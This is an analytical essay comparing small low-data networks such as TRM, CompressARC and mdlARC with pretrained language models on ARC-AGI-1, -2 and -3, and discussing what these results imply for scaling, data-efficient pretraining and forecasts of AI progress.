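The Decoder reported in late 2025 that TRM, a network with only seven million weights, had beaten o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so small networks seemed to be catching up. But TRM's ARC-AGI-1 score came from the easier public set, and its lead over Gemini on ARC-AGI-2 was very small. McGovern's TRM solved eight of the 120 semi-private puzzles, and Gemini's 4.9% corresponds to about six.

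Vahdati and colleagues concluded from TRM and CompressARC that "competitive performance need not require massive scale". The two were competitive with many language models in 2025, but the leading models have since moved far ahead. According to ARC Prize's *Results* page, GPT-6.2 scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

For December 2026, people are most likely to compare the 76-million-weight model's 35.69% on the semi-private set with the 91.25% that the contest winner, Fields Model, scored on the private set. The difference in sets probably makes the small model look slightly better than it is. NVARC averaged 28.96% on the semi-private set in Nguyen and Trinh's runs but won the 2025 contest with 24.03% on the private set. If the small model lost the same share of its score, it would get about 30% on the private set. The gap would then be about 61 points instead of 56, so the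 difference in sets matters little.

Frieder's 87.22% is more directly comparable with the 35.69% because both come from the same leaderboard. They are nearly 52 points apart. A year earlier, McGovern's TRM and NVARC were 22 points apart on the semi-private set. The pretrained system's lead has more than doubled in points, but the ratio of its score to the small network's has fallen from 4.3 to 2.4. That ratio had to fall somewhat because no score can exceed 100%.

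Some pretrained systems score below the 76-million-weight model's 35.69%. Nguyen and Trinh's improved NVARC averaged 33.06% over five runs and reached 34.86% in the best one. The gap is too small to show that the small model is better, but NVARC has over 50 times as many weights. Several general models from 2026 also score below the small model, including Reflection's Beam 1.0 (23.5%) and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (10.3%). Those models can do much besides ARC, and their developers may have made little effort to prepare them for it.

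It isn't clear that the 76-million-weight model caught up with NVARC on little data, because it may have trained on many generated puzzles.

### From public to hidden puzzles

Most scores for small networks come from public puzzles, which the networks' designers can study and test on as often as they like. HRM scored nine points lower on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set than on its public set, which may be partly because the semi-private puzzles are harder. ARC Prize calibrated the two ARC-AGI-2 sets to be equally difficult, and HRM's score fell from 5% on the public set to 2% on the semi-private set, a difference of only three or four puzzles.

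McGovern's experiment shows that public and hidden scores can come from different training procedures as well as different puzzles. McGovern first trained TRM in the usual way on 1,280 public puzzles, which took 48 hours on four H100s, and the network scored 10% on the public evaluation set. The contest allows only about 1/32 of that computation, too little to train from scratch on the hidden puzzles. McGovern therefore uploaded the trained network, gave the hidden puzzles new identifiers and trained all the weights on those puzzles' demonstration pairs for another 12,500 steps. The adapted network scored 6.67% on the semi-private set.

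The drop from 10% to 6.67% is weak evidence that TRM had overfitted to the public puzzles. It amounts to four puzzles out of 120, which could easily be chance. The network also trained on far fewer examples of each hidden puzzle, at most 40,000 in the contest compared with roughly 420,000 of each public puzzle during the long training. McGovern also had to cut the number of augmented versions used to vote on each answer from 1,000 to 512 or 256. Results vary even between runs of the same training on public puzzles, since Jolicoeur-Martineau's original TRM scored 7.8% and McGovern's copy scored 10%.

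McGovern's other attempts provide somewhat better evidence of overfitting. A version trained on more public puzzles for twice as many epochs scored 4.25% after adaptation. Another, trained for a million epochs on 230 hard puzzles, scored 1.27%. McGovern thinks other settings might well have produced better results, and the scores are low enough for luck to play a large part. Still, longer training on public puzzles evidently didn't reliably help with hidden ones.

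In McGovern's preliminary tests, TRM scored near zero when only the new identifiers were adapted, while VARC solved a third of the ConceptARC puzzles when only its learned token could change. TRM's shared network may therefore contain fewer operations that it can reuse for a new rule. But the two results are hard to compare because VARC had also trained on Re-ARC and faced easier puzzles.

Pretrained systems also score lower on hidden puzzles than on public ones, so a public score is a poor substitute for a hidden one however a system learned. Land's solver scored 76.11% on the public ARC-AGI-2 set and 72.9% on the semi-private set. The relative drop can be much larger on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones.

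### Scores at the same cost

A small network can cost about as much to use as a pretrained model and score much lower. On ARC-AGI-2, TRM scored 6.2% at $2.10 per puzzle in ARC Prize's testing, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20. On ARC-AGI-1, TRM scored 40% at $1.76 per puzzle, and Vahdati and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6 at 93.0% for $1.88.

These prices don't cover the same things, though. TRM's cost includes all of its training, because it has to train on the puzzles it will answer. A commercial model's price includes only the share of its pretraining cost that the provider passes on to each customer. Training TRM is far cheaper than pretraining Claude for someone who wants a system only for ARC, but anyone who can already use Claude doesn't need to pay for its pretraining again.

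TRM is also expensive for a low-data system. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports a similar score for mdlARC at less than a fifth of a cent per puzzle (67 cents over 400 puzzles), about a thousandth of TRM's cost. AlexNot costs even less, and none of the pretrained systems in the table is nearly as cheap as either. The two cheaper systems have modest scores on ARC-AGI-2, at 7% and 13.33%.

The contest is the fairest test of how efficiently systems run because every entry gets the same hardware and time. Under those limits, Frieder's system solves well over twice as many puzzles as the 76-million-weight model, despite being far larger. A smaller network can do more training or try more answers in 12 hours, but the pretrained agents gain more from that time by writing and checking programs.

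The results could differ at other budgets. Roye-Azar and colleagues compared TRM with Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model to which they applied simple fine-tuning, and found that TRM was much faster and used far less memory. TRM predicts all the cells of a grid at once, while Llama generates them one at a time. TRM's speed is useful where hardware is very limited, but it doesn't help with a puzzle whose rule TRM has failed to learn.

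### What people supply besides data

Describing a small network as "trained on about a thousand puzzles" leaves out most of what people contribute to it. The clearest example is symmetry. A TRM variant's ARC-AGI-1 score rose by 13 points when its designers made colours interchangeable. Adding coordinates that mark which cells correspond raised mdlARC's score by 20 points. A programmer can write each of these facts in a few lines of code, but a network might need a great many examples to learn it.

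Augmentation supplies similar knowledge in the form of extra training examples. HRM's procedure, which Shakhvalieva and colleagues reuse, also moves the training grids to random positions on the canvas. Whoever designs these augmentations has to know that moving, turning or recolouring a grid leaves the ARC rule unchanged. The same knowledge helps again at test time, when the network's answers to augmented versions of a puzzle are combined by vote.

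Example generators contain the most specific knowledge, since each one encodes a puzzle's rule. They doubled the ARC-AGI-2 score of Zhao and colleagues' network, but *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training*, a model page for a later run of TRM, reports no clear improvement from adding the Re-ARC generators. This may be because Re-ARC covers only the 400 easier rules of the ARC-AGI-1 training set, while Zhao and colleagues also had generators for all 1,000 ARC-AGI-2 training puzzles.

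HRM, TRM and mdlARC also train on the demonstration pairs of all the test puzzles together. This gives them 120 additional puzzles of the right difficulty, which is a lot when they have only about a thousand others. Using the demonstrations isn't an unfair advantage in itself, because a language model also reads a test puzzle's demonstrations.

Finally, designers choose a network's settings by looking at public puzzles. Vakde, who built mdlARC, says that every concept in the evaluation set also occurs in the training set. If so, a designer who studies the training puzzles can provide an operation for every concept the test requires. Designers may also be tempted to keep whichever design does best on the public evaluation set. McGovern tried to avoid this by holding back ten evaluation puzzles, but ten were too few to show which version was better.

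### What pretrained systems receive

Pretrained systems get most of this help too, and much more. NVARC, for example, uses augmentation and test-time training, and it trained on millions of ARC-like examples before the contest. NVIDIA, whose team built it, credits synthetic data, test-time training and "disciplined engineering" rather than giant models. That account is reasonable if the comparison is with the largest commercial models, but NVARC still starts from a pretrained language model.

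In *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), another contest team considered ARC's public puzzles too few to train a large model directly. It therefore generated more than 2.3 million puzzles with programs based on symmetries, paths through the grid and cellular automata, in which simple local rules repeatedly update every cell. These teams' models evidently still needed practice on grids after pretraining on text. Vahdati and colleagues cite the 2025 winners' reliance on synthetic examples as confirmation that reasoning "remains knowledge-bound".

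Pretraining is harder to audit. The data includes vast amounts of text and code, probably with discussions of ARC, and it gives a language model ready-made concepts of symmetry, containment and counting, along with the code to apply them. Outsiders can't list everything GPT-6.2 has learned that helps with ARC, the way they can list the operations in AlexNot or the layers in CompressARC.

Training data and hand-written rules have no common unit of measurement. The rule that colours are interchangeable takes very few bits to state, but it can help a solver more than gigabytes of unrelated text. Counting only bytes of data therefore understates how much prior knowledge the small networks rely on, while treating every hand-written rule as equal to pretraining on a large body of text would greatly overstate it.

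The small networks use far less raw data. Without generated puzzles, the best published scores on the public ARC-AGI-2 set are around 18%, and those networks learned from little more than ARC's own puzzles. No pretrained model has reached that score with so little data, because a model trained on so little would no longer be pretrained. Vakde therefore considers ARC unsolved as a test of data efficiency, excluding language models and systems that rely on a lot of synthetic data or human knowledge. An experiment that gave a small network and a language model the same total knowledge would first need a way to measure that knowledge.

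### Interactive games

The pretrained models' greatest advantage is the range of tasks they can do. GPT-6.2 scores above 95% on all three versions of ARC-AGI, with the more favourable harness on the third, and it can also write software. ARC Prize had to train separate TRM networks for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, although the puzzles have the same format. Starting from a language model doesn't guarantee range, since NVARC started from one and its developers trained it to do little except write answer grids.

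A small network once outperformed other AI systems on interactive games. In July 2025, ARC Prize released a preview of ARC-AGI-3 with six games. The best AI system was StochasticGoose, a small convolutional network (a type long used to recognise images) that learned during play which actions would change the screen. It learned from its own moves rather than from demonstration pairs or the internet. Vahdati and colleagues report that it scored 12.58% on a measure of how efficiently it used its actions. People did far better, with over 1,200 players completing more than 3,900 games.

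Pretrained models did badly at first on the full benchmark, which came out in March 2026. The best verified score on its semi-private games was 0.51%, according to Zeng and colleagues. StochasticGoose played different games in the preview, so this doesn't show that it was better.

By the end of June, the top three open-source contest entries all used pretrained models. ARC Prize describes the leader, The Duck by Tufa Labs, as a "spiritual successor" to StochasticGoose, but the two work very differently. The Duck runs Qwen 3.6, a language model with 27 billion weights, and treats each game as a programming problem. It turns the state of the game into Python variables, writes code to examine them, makes a move and checks the result. Tufa Labs attributed its progress to better base models and the ability to process images, and found that hand-made tools hindered the model. The second and third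 entries both used Gemma, a 31-billion-weight model from Google.

Faisal reports that Tufa Labs later won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. Frieder's system reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games or using a learned policy to explore them. Its agents make a few moves at a time to test a guess about the rules, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files they can consult later. StochasticGoose had to learn from scratch which actions were worth trying, whereas a pretrained model can guess from the start that a coloured square might be a button or a door, and needs only a few moves to check.

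## Whether low-data success counts against scaling

Small networks have solved ARC puzzles without large-scale pretraining, which refutes the claim that no system can. This does not show that pretraining is a poor way to build capable AI, a claim that matters more to anyone deciding what to build. The strongest evidence against relying on pretraining alone comes from large language models that did badly on ARC.

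### The argument, premise by premise

An ambitious case against scaling runs as follows:

1. Abstract reasoning is central to intelligence.
2. ARC measures abstract reasoning.
3. Small models solve ARC without large-scale pretraining.
4. So large-scale pretraining is unnecessary for intelligence.

Liao and Gu come close to this conclusion and claim more than most other sceptics of scale. They write of CompressARC, "We challenge the assumption that intelligence must arise from massive pretraining".

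Few people would dispute that abstract reasoning is central to intelligence, but the argument against scaling also requires that a method that produces abstract reasoning can produce the rest of intelligence. According to *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Chollet considers the ability to handle new problems necessary for general AI but not sufficient. If he is right, a system might learn to reason abstractly from a few grids and still need a vast amount of text to become a competent lawyer.

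People have questioned whether ARC measures abstract reasoning since brute-force programs did well in the 2020 contest. Chollet and colleagues took this as a flaw in the puzzles, not as a sign that brute force can reason. A defender of scaling can likewise argue that a puzzle can't have required much reasoning if a small network with 7 million weights solved it. This reply is fair for some puzzles, but someone who uses it every time will never count a small system's success as evidence.

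*PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a model that produces the right grid can also use the puzzle's rule in other ways. It adds five tests: definition, classification, generation, editing and inversion. On ARC-AGI-1's training puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 at low effort got 87.6% of the output grids right but passed all five tests on only 37.6% of the puzzles. Kimi K2.5 got 63.4% of the grids right and passed all five tests on 38.6% of the puzzles. The usual ARC score can therefore rank two models differently from a broader test of the same rules. But passing all five tests is demanding. A model with an independent 80% chance of passing each one would pass them all only 33% of the time, so it would help to know how people score.

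Vakde, who built mdlARC, thinks language models are learning to solve ARC puzzles and "not general abstract reasoning". Vakde argues that if their later training had taught them to reason generally, a model that did well on ARC-AGI-1 would automatically have done well on ARC-AGI-2. But mdlARC does worse by this standard than the language models. Its score drops 84%, from 44% to 7%, while the seven systems that Vahdati and colleagues compared lost between 23% and 77%. Anyone who dismisses the language models' scores as mere skill at ARC should also dismiss the small networks' scores, since those networks have trained on little else.

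Small models can solve some ARC puzzles but not others. Glass and colleagues' STRM solves half of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 8.3% of the ARC-AGI-2 ones. Pretrained models' scores can drop just as sharply. In ARC Prize's results table, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3.

If a small network solves a puzzle without pretraining, that puzzle doesn't require pretraining. This is evidence about harder puzzles only if they need the same abilities. The puzzles a small network solves are not a random sample, and it may solve them because their rules take fewer steps. STRM was still improving when its training ended, so its limit is unknown, but its 50% score on the easier puzzles is no reason to expect that longer training would solve the harder ones.

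If CompressARC's 20% showed that intelligence doesn't need pretraining, the same reasoning would show that it doesn't need learning at all. Liao and Gu's own comparison includes a brute-force rule search that scored 40% on the private ARC-AGI-1 set without any training. Case and Danger accept part of this when they write that "symbolic reasoning alone can exhibit non-trivial fluid intelligence", but they don't want the field to give up neural networks. The more natural explanation of the search's score is that people did the learning and wrote down the results as grid operations. This also explains part of the small networks' success, because their designers built in knowledge about grids too.

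### Necessary, sufficient or practical

People who argue about scaling often run three claims together:

- **Necessity:** no system can reach a given level of ability without large-scale pretraining. A single counterexample refutes this.
- **Sufficiency:** a system will reach that level if its developers pretrain it on enough data with enough computing power. A very large pretrained model that still fails is evidence against this.
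- **Practicality:** pretraining is the cheapest or most reliable way to get there. Only a comparison of costs, scores and range of tasks can test this.

The table shows how a score by a system trained from scratch would bear on each claim.

| Score without large-scale pretraining | Necessity | Sufficiency | Practicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | False for the puzzles solved | No evidence | No evidence |
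| 45% | False for nearly half the puzzles, possibly true for reaching an average person's score | No evidence | In doubt for ARC if the system is also cheap |
| 90% | False for ARC | No evidence | Probably false for ARC if the system is also cheap, open for other tasks |

No score in the table bears on sufficiency, because a system without pretraining can't show what pretraining achieves.

CompressARC reached 20% on ARC-AGI-1 and TRM reached 45%. The small looped network URM did better, solving 61.8% of the public evaluation puzzles with two guesses. The average online worker in LeGris and colleagues' study solved 60.2% with two tries, so large-scale pretraining is not necessary to match an average online worker on ARC-AGI-1. Nobody has shown this yet for ARC-AGI-2. CHARM's 46.7% on that benchmark is below the average of 53% to 60% for paid volunteers, and CHARM also had examples from hand-written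 generators.

If a model trained from scratch scored 90% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, that would show that ARC doesn't require pretraining. But it wouldn't settle what a company should build, because the company presumably wants a system that can do more than ARC.

Results from pretrained models count against the claim that scaling up pretraining is enough for abstract reasoning. GPT-4.5 was very large and still failed about nine in ten ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In October 2026, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored only 22.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2, although it is probably far from the largest model of its time. Vakde notes that base models, which have had pretraining but no further training in reasoning, still score below 10% on ARC-AGI-2. The models that now score above 90% were also trained with reinforcement learning and reason at length on each puzzle, so they don't show that pretraining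 is enough either.

Defenders of scaling can reply that o3's success supports scaling, because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also use more computing power. That is reasonable if they define "scaling" in advance. But if the term covers every use of computing power, including CompressARC's 20 minutes of training per puzzle, hardly any result could count against scaling.

### What the sceptics have claimed

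Jolicoeur-Martineau, who built TRM, has called reliance on giant models "a trap". Giant models are indeed unnecessary for nearly half of ARC-AGI-1, but pretrained models now hold the top scores, so avoiding giant models is no longer good advice for getting the highest ARC score. It is better advice for researchers choosing what to study. One person with four processors built a network that several other groups then improved, which would hardly be possible if every experiment required a frontier model.

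Although Liao and Gu challenge pretraining, they present CompressARC only as a proof of concept for a "possible alternative" that could also complement it. Their main complaint is that dependence on high-quality data "has put the field in a chokehold" on problems where little data exists. Scaling up the data can't help much with those problems unless data from elsewhere transfers. This is probably the best reason to keep working on methods like CompressARC, even if pretraining works better everywhere else.

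Mithil Vakde is the most ambitious about learning from little data. Vakde writes on a personal website that solving sample efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from each example, "should directly lead to superintelligence", and adds, "I expect to beat every LLM soon". So far mdlARC has beaten many older language models on ARC-AGI-1 but none of the current leaders, so this prediction has little support yet. Vakde is also "very bullish on LLMs" and expects their scores to keep rising with more data and computing power. The two views are consistent. Vakde thinks language models learn very inefficiently, but an inefficient learner can still become very capable if its developers can get enough data.

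### Chollet before and after o3

In a 2024 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel repeatedly asked Chollet why the best language model wouldn't master ARC within a year. According to *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast*, a forum post about the interview, Chollet said this was an empirical question, but he doubted that approaches driven by scaling would succeed and thought they had reached a plateau.

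The 2024 competition seemed to support this view. Chollet and colleagues wrote that AI systems had grown and memorised more data since 2020 while their generality stayed "roughly static". They also noticed that a second leaderboard had almost the same top score as the contest, although it allowed about 1,000 times as much computing power, and suggested that "massive compute may not be necessary" to beat ARC.

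Later that December, o3 scored 87.5% using massive compute. "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3," Chollet wrote, in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced. Chollet and colleagues' guess about computing power came true in 2026, when Frieder's system did about as well on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with the contest's modest hardware. However, that system started from a pretrained model.

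Since o3, Chollet has directed the criticism at pretraining alone. Chollet (2025) stated in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization". The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he credits the progress since 2024 to test-time adaptation, in which a system changes its state or composes a new program for each problem. His evidence includes GPT-4.5's score of about 10%, compared with human scores above 95%. This comparison overstates the gap, because the average online worker scored much lower than 95%.

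This narrower position fits the results well. GPT-4.5 did fail, and the systems that succeeded do much more work on each puzzle. Chollet had also proposed combining deep learning with program search long before o3, so the emphasis on adaptation isn't an after-the-fact excuse. But the doubts in 2024 extended to systems based on language models, and such systems now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Chollet was right about frozen models that answer directly, but he underestimated how far developers could get by building on them.

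### The bitter lesson

In 2019 the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton published a short essay called *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built their own knowledge into their systems. In his account, this helped at first, but then progress levelled off, and general methods that could use ever more computing power, namely search and learning, overtook these systems.

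The history of ARC-AGI-1 fits this pattern fairly well. According to Chollet and colleagues, progress after the 2020 contest came mainly from better hand-written sets of operations. The top private score rose from about 20% in 2020 to 33% by early 2024. During the 2024 contest, a pretrained model that trained further on each test puzzle raised the top private score to 55.5%. By the end of that year, o3 had passed 75% on the semi-private set.

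On this reading, designers repeat an old mistake when they give small networks knowledge of the task, through CompressARC's specialised layers, mdlARC's grid coordinates and CHARM's example generators. That knowledge helps on ARC, but designers would have to replace most of it for another kind of problem.

But Sutton's argument favours learning in general, not just learning from internet text. A small network that starts from random weights also learns, and CompressARC uses gradient descent instead of an infeasible search through programs. The pretrained contest systems contain a lot of knowledge about ARC. NVARC was trained on millions of ARC-like examples, and Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than a simple method with more computing power.

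Vakde uses the bitter lesson to argue the other side. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* calls augmentation, generated puzzles and designed-in biases "anti-bitter lesson tricks" and urges researchers to remove them. It treats the need for such tricks as a sign that breakthroughs are still missing. A network that did well without them would be hard to dismiss as hand-built, but mdlARC still relies on augmentation and grid coordinates.

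The bitter lesson is a generalisation from past cases in which researchers could keep adding computing power and often data. It is a weaker guide when the data is fixed at a thousand puzzles. More computation can then extract more from those puzzles, but information that isn't in them has to come from the model's design or from other data.

### Pretraining as a source of knowledge

Chollet and colleagues' comparison makes the pretrained and hand-built approaches look more alike. A program search combines a few general operations into long chains. A pretrained model has a vast number of specialised "building blocks" in its weights, which test-time training combines in shallower ways. On this view, Icecuber's program and a language model both start with a stock of operations, but Icecuber wrote the program's by hand, while the language model learned its own from text and code.

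If this is roughly right, low-data success shows that a small amount of well-chosen knowledge helps a lot on ARC, not that a system can do without knowledge. ARC also makes it unusually easy for designers to supply that knowledge themselves, because Chollet left out language and facts about the world. Nobody can write down what a doctor knows in a few lines of code, and a model trained on millions of medical texts doesn't need anyone to.

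ARC requires few facts, so good results from small networks are roughly what one would expect even if scaling were the right approach to nearly everything else. The pretrained models' lead is more surprising, because training on internet text and code should give them little advantage on such a test. They may have learned general methods from that training, such as testing a guess against every example. They may also have been trained on a lot of ARC-like material, and published experiments don't show how much each factor contributes.

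The clearest advantage of pretrained models is the range of tasks they can do, whereas TRM can only turn one grid into another. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem about covering networks with loops, and also completed the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team thinks that success on ARC-AGI-3 and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude both depend on choosing goals, planning, remembering and exploring.

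A sceptic could fairly object that this compares a finished product with a training method, since the claim is only that TRM's way of learning might work elsewhere, not that its weights can prove theorems. But someone would still have to prepare each new task. ARC came with a thousand carefully designed puzzles, an exact way to score answers and symmetries that people had already identified. A developer who had to provide all this for every task might well find it less work to pretrain one model and use it for all of them.

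OpenAI's example also shows that a model can prove a famous conjecture and still fail at simple games if it can't keep track of what it has learned while playing. The same GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness discarded its earlier reasoning.

### Using both

Winning contest entries have combined pretraining with learning at test time since 2024. ARC Prize describes the 2025 winner, NVARC, as an ensemble of a language model with test-time training and components based on TRM. TRM, a small network that seemed to compete with language models, became part of a system built around one. The 2025 runner-up used a language model that repeatedly revises its answer. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, Frieder's 2026 system also learns at test time, but by taking notes instead of changing its weights.

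Chollet's own plan also combines training on large datasets with a search on each new problem. The Decoder reports that deep learning would extract reusable abstractions from massive datasets and store them in a growing library. Given a new problem, a neural network would suggest promising pieces from the library, and a program search would assemble them. Chollet therefore accepts the use of large amounts of data but objects to stopping after pretraining.

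Pretraining and test-time work may therefore be complements. Pretraining supplies useful operations and sensible first guesses, and test-time work finds the combination that fits the puzzle. Losing either part should then make a good system much worse. Frozen models did badly when they predicted grids directly, which is strong evidence for test-time work. The evidence for pretraining is weaker because the matching comparison with random starting weights is missing. A winning combination also doesn't prove that the system needed each part. ARC Prize doesn't report how many points the TRM components added to NVARC, and they may have added few.

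### Results that would favour each side

Another score of around 45% on ARC-AGI-1 would change little. Vakde is "pretty sure" that a transformer trained from scratch can reach 65%, which would be impressive for such a simple design but only slightly above URM. These results would do more for the sceptics of scale:

- **A high score on hard, hidden puzzles.** A network that trained only on ARC's own puzzles and passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set would refute the necessity claim for the whole format. The 76-million-weight model's 35.69% would already be a sizeable step if its developer showed that it used no generated examples.
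- **The same method in a new domain.** If one low-data method did well on several unrelated tasks without a person redesigning it for each, it would begin to threaten the practicality claim.
- **A language model that doesn't need its text.** If NVARC did equally well from random weights, its pretraining would turn out to contribute little on ARC.

The opposite result in that last experiment would most strengthen the case for pretraining, especially if the text contained no ARC material. The case would also be stronger if models trained from scratch stopped improving on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles while still scoring well below pretrained models, despite more training and better designs.

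ARC-AGI-4 could provide another test. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize Foundation plans to release it in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the use of known ones. Leading language models at first scored close to zero on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, then above 90% once developers had new models and better harnesses. Near-zero scores on the new benchmark would support Chollet's view that pretrained models do well mainly where their training has prepared them. A high score in the first week, before anyone could train on the format, would be the best evidence so far that their skill carries over to new kinds of problems.

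## Whether data-efficient learning extends beyond puzzles, and what forecasts would change

Language models can also learn from less data than they usually get. In small experiments, researchers have matched the results of ordinary training using a fifth to a tenth of the text, but they needed far more computing power. An attempt to turn TRM into a model that generates its output one symbol at a time failed. For forecasts of AI progress, a tenfold gain in data efficiency would matter enormously if data is the main limit on developers, and much less if computing power is.

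### What ARC has that other fields lack

ARC puzzles are exact, and their rules are short. The 2 by 2 puzzle from ARC Prize's guide allows only 36 different examples, so its three demonstration pairs cover a twelfth of them. Designers also know which changes leave a rule intact, so they can turn one puzzle into millions of versions. Roye-Azar and colleagues add that TRM's design favours small grids.

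Ordinary text has few symmetries like those in ARC puzzles. Swapping two colours throughout a puzzle preserves its rule, but swapping "dog" and "man" in "the dog bit the man" changes what happened. Software and parts of science have more of these symmetries. Renaming a variable everywhere leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, and rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy. Low-data methods may therefore work better in those fields than on ordinary text.

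Facts are harder to learn from little data than rules are. A model can work out a rule of grammar from thousands of different sentences, but it can't work out the date of a treaty or the name of a function in a software library from sentences about other things. Suppose a developer trains a model on a random tenth of a large text collection. A fact with 50 separate mentions in the full collection has a 99.5% chance of appearing in the sample. With ten mentions the chance is 65%, and with one it is 10%. A better method can learn more from the mentions that remain, but it can't recover a fact that is missing from the sample.

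A system can look up facts as well as remember them, so it is hard to say how much of the work in language, science or software depends on remembered facts. A coding agent can read a library's documentation instead of memorising it. But it has to understand what it reads, and so far models have learned to do that by training on a lot of text.

### Language models trained on less text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked in *Pre-training under infinite compute* how good a language model can get with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited computing power. They expect the question to become practical, because each year the supply of web text grows by about 3% while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold.

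Repeating the text and enlarging the network soon stops helping, because the network starts to memorise the text. With the usual settings, a network with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues found two remedies.

The first is much stronger weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step and so discourages memorising. The best setting for their largest networks was about 30 times the standard one. With it, the loss fell steadily as the network grew, following

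L = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is the number of weights in billions. This gives 3.60 for 300 million weights and 3.47 for 1.4 billion. Even an infinitely large network would not get below 3.43.

The second remedy is an ensemble, in which several networks train separately from different random starting weights and their predictions are averaged. Each network probably picks up somewhat different features of the text. Three networks of 300 million weights each had a combined loss below 3.43, the limit that a single network could approach only at infinite size. With settings chosen for large ensembles, the predicted limit was 3.27. A loss of 3.43 is equivalent to choosing among about 31 equally likely next tokens, and a loss of 3.27 to choosing among about 26.

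Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match a combination of larger networks and larger ensembles. This estimate compares theoretical limits, since nobody can train infinitely many infinitely large networks. Their prediction that the gain persists with more text is also an extrapolation. But the finished model need not be huge, because they trained one network of 300 million weights to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit.

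Kim and colleagues got their largest gain from continued pretraining on mathematical text. With repeated passes over 4 billion tokens and an ensemble, they did better than the usual method did with all 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency. The model had already been pretrained, so this result shows how efficiently it can add to what it has learned, but not how little data it needs in total.

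NanoGPT Slowrun, a benchmark from Q Labs, sets a similar task with 100 million tokens. Entrants may use unlimited computing power, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. In March 2026, qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported a tenfold gain in data efficiency. An ensemble of networks with 1.8 billion weights each, 18 billion in total, performed as well as a standard model normally would with a billion tokens. This is stronger evidence than the 5.17-fold estimate because it comes from models that were actually trained.

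Learning from less data in this way takes a lot of computing power. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. Under a common rule of 20 tokens per weight, a standard model for a billion tokens would have 50 million weights. A single pass of the Slowrun ensemble over its much smaller text takes 36 times as much computation as that model's entire training. Kim and colleagues' tuned networks made eight to 16 passes. The small ARC networks also use more computation to learn from less data.

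These experiments are also very small by current standards. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that the main text collection behind GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had about 9 billion tokens, 90 times the Slowrun budget. A tenfold gain at this scale makes a similar gain for a leading model plausible, but that gain could easily be smaller.

### Tiny recursive models on sequences

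The Slowrun and Kim's experiments use fairly ordinary networks, so they don't show whether TRM's way of revising an answer would help with language. In *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models*, Rauba, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2026) built a version of TRM that predicts the next symbol, as language models do.

The researchers had to make two changes to TRM so that it could predict text. TRM normally processes the whole canvas at once, but a model that predicts text mustn't have access to the symbols it is about to predict, so they hid everything that comes later. They also reset TRM's current answer and latent state for each new prediction, because states from earlier predictions could carry information that an ordinary text model wouldn't have.

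Rauba and colleagues tested the result on adding numbers, copying a string and reversing it. All the networks did the same number of layer passes per prediction. The table shows the share of characters each got right:

| Network | Addition | Copying | Reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with separate layers | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Transformer that reuses one layer | 66% | 100% | 100% |
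| TRM adapted to predict the next symbol | 12% | 11% | 10% |

The adapted TRM did little better than guessing. The researchers conclude that this version of TRM is not a promising direction, but acknowledge that larger models might behave differently.

A network that can't even copy a string has probably failed to train properly, so the result is weak evidence of how useful revision would be in a text model that did train. The reset may be part of the problem, since HRM, at least, got much of its ARC score from rounds that build on an unfinished answer. Rauba and colleagues also found that a simpler network with two states, but without TRM's inner loop, did well.

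In their middle row, looping lowered the score on addition by 14 points, though it clearly helped Gao and colleagues' network on ARC. The benefit of looping therefore seems to depend on the task, or perhaps on how scarce the data is, since a program generated these exercises and could produce as many as needed. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't test learning from little data. It also includes no natural language tasks.

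### A tenfold gain in a forecast

Suppose a forecaster expects some ability to appear in a model ten times as large as today's best, trained on ten times as much text. Training that model would take 100 times as much computation. If computing power grows fourfold a year, that much will be available in about 3.3 years (log 100 / log 4). If the supply of text grows by 3% a year, it will take about 78 years to grow tenfold (log 10 / log 1.03).

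A new method that needs only a tenth of the text removes the second wait entirely. How long the first wait then lasts depends on what the method does to computation:

| What limits the forecast | No new method | Tenfold less text and tenfold less computation | Tenfold less text but 36 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 78 years | 1.7 years | 5.9 years |
| Computing power | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |

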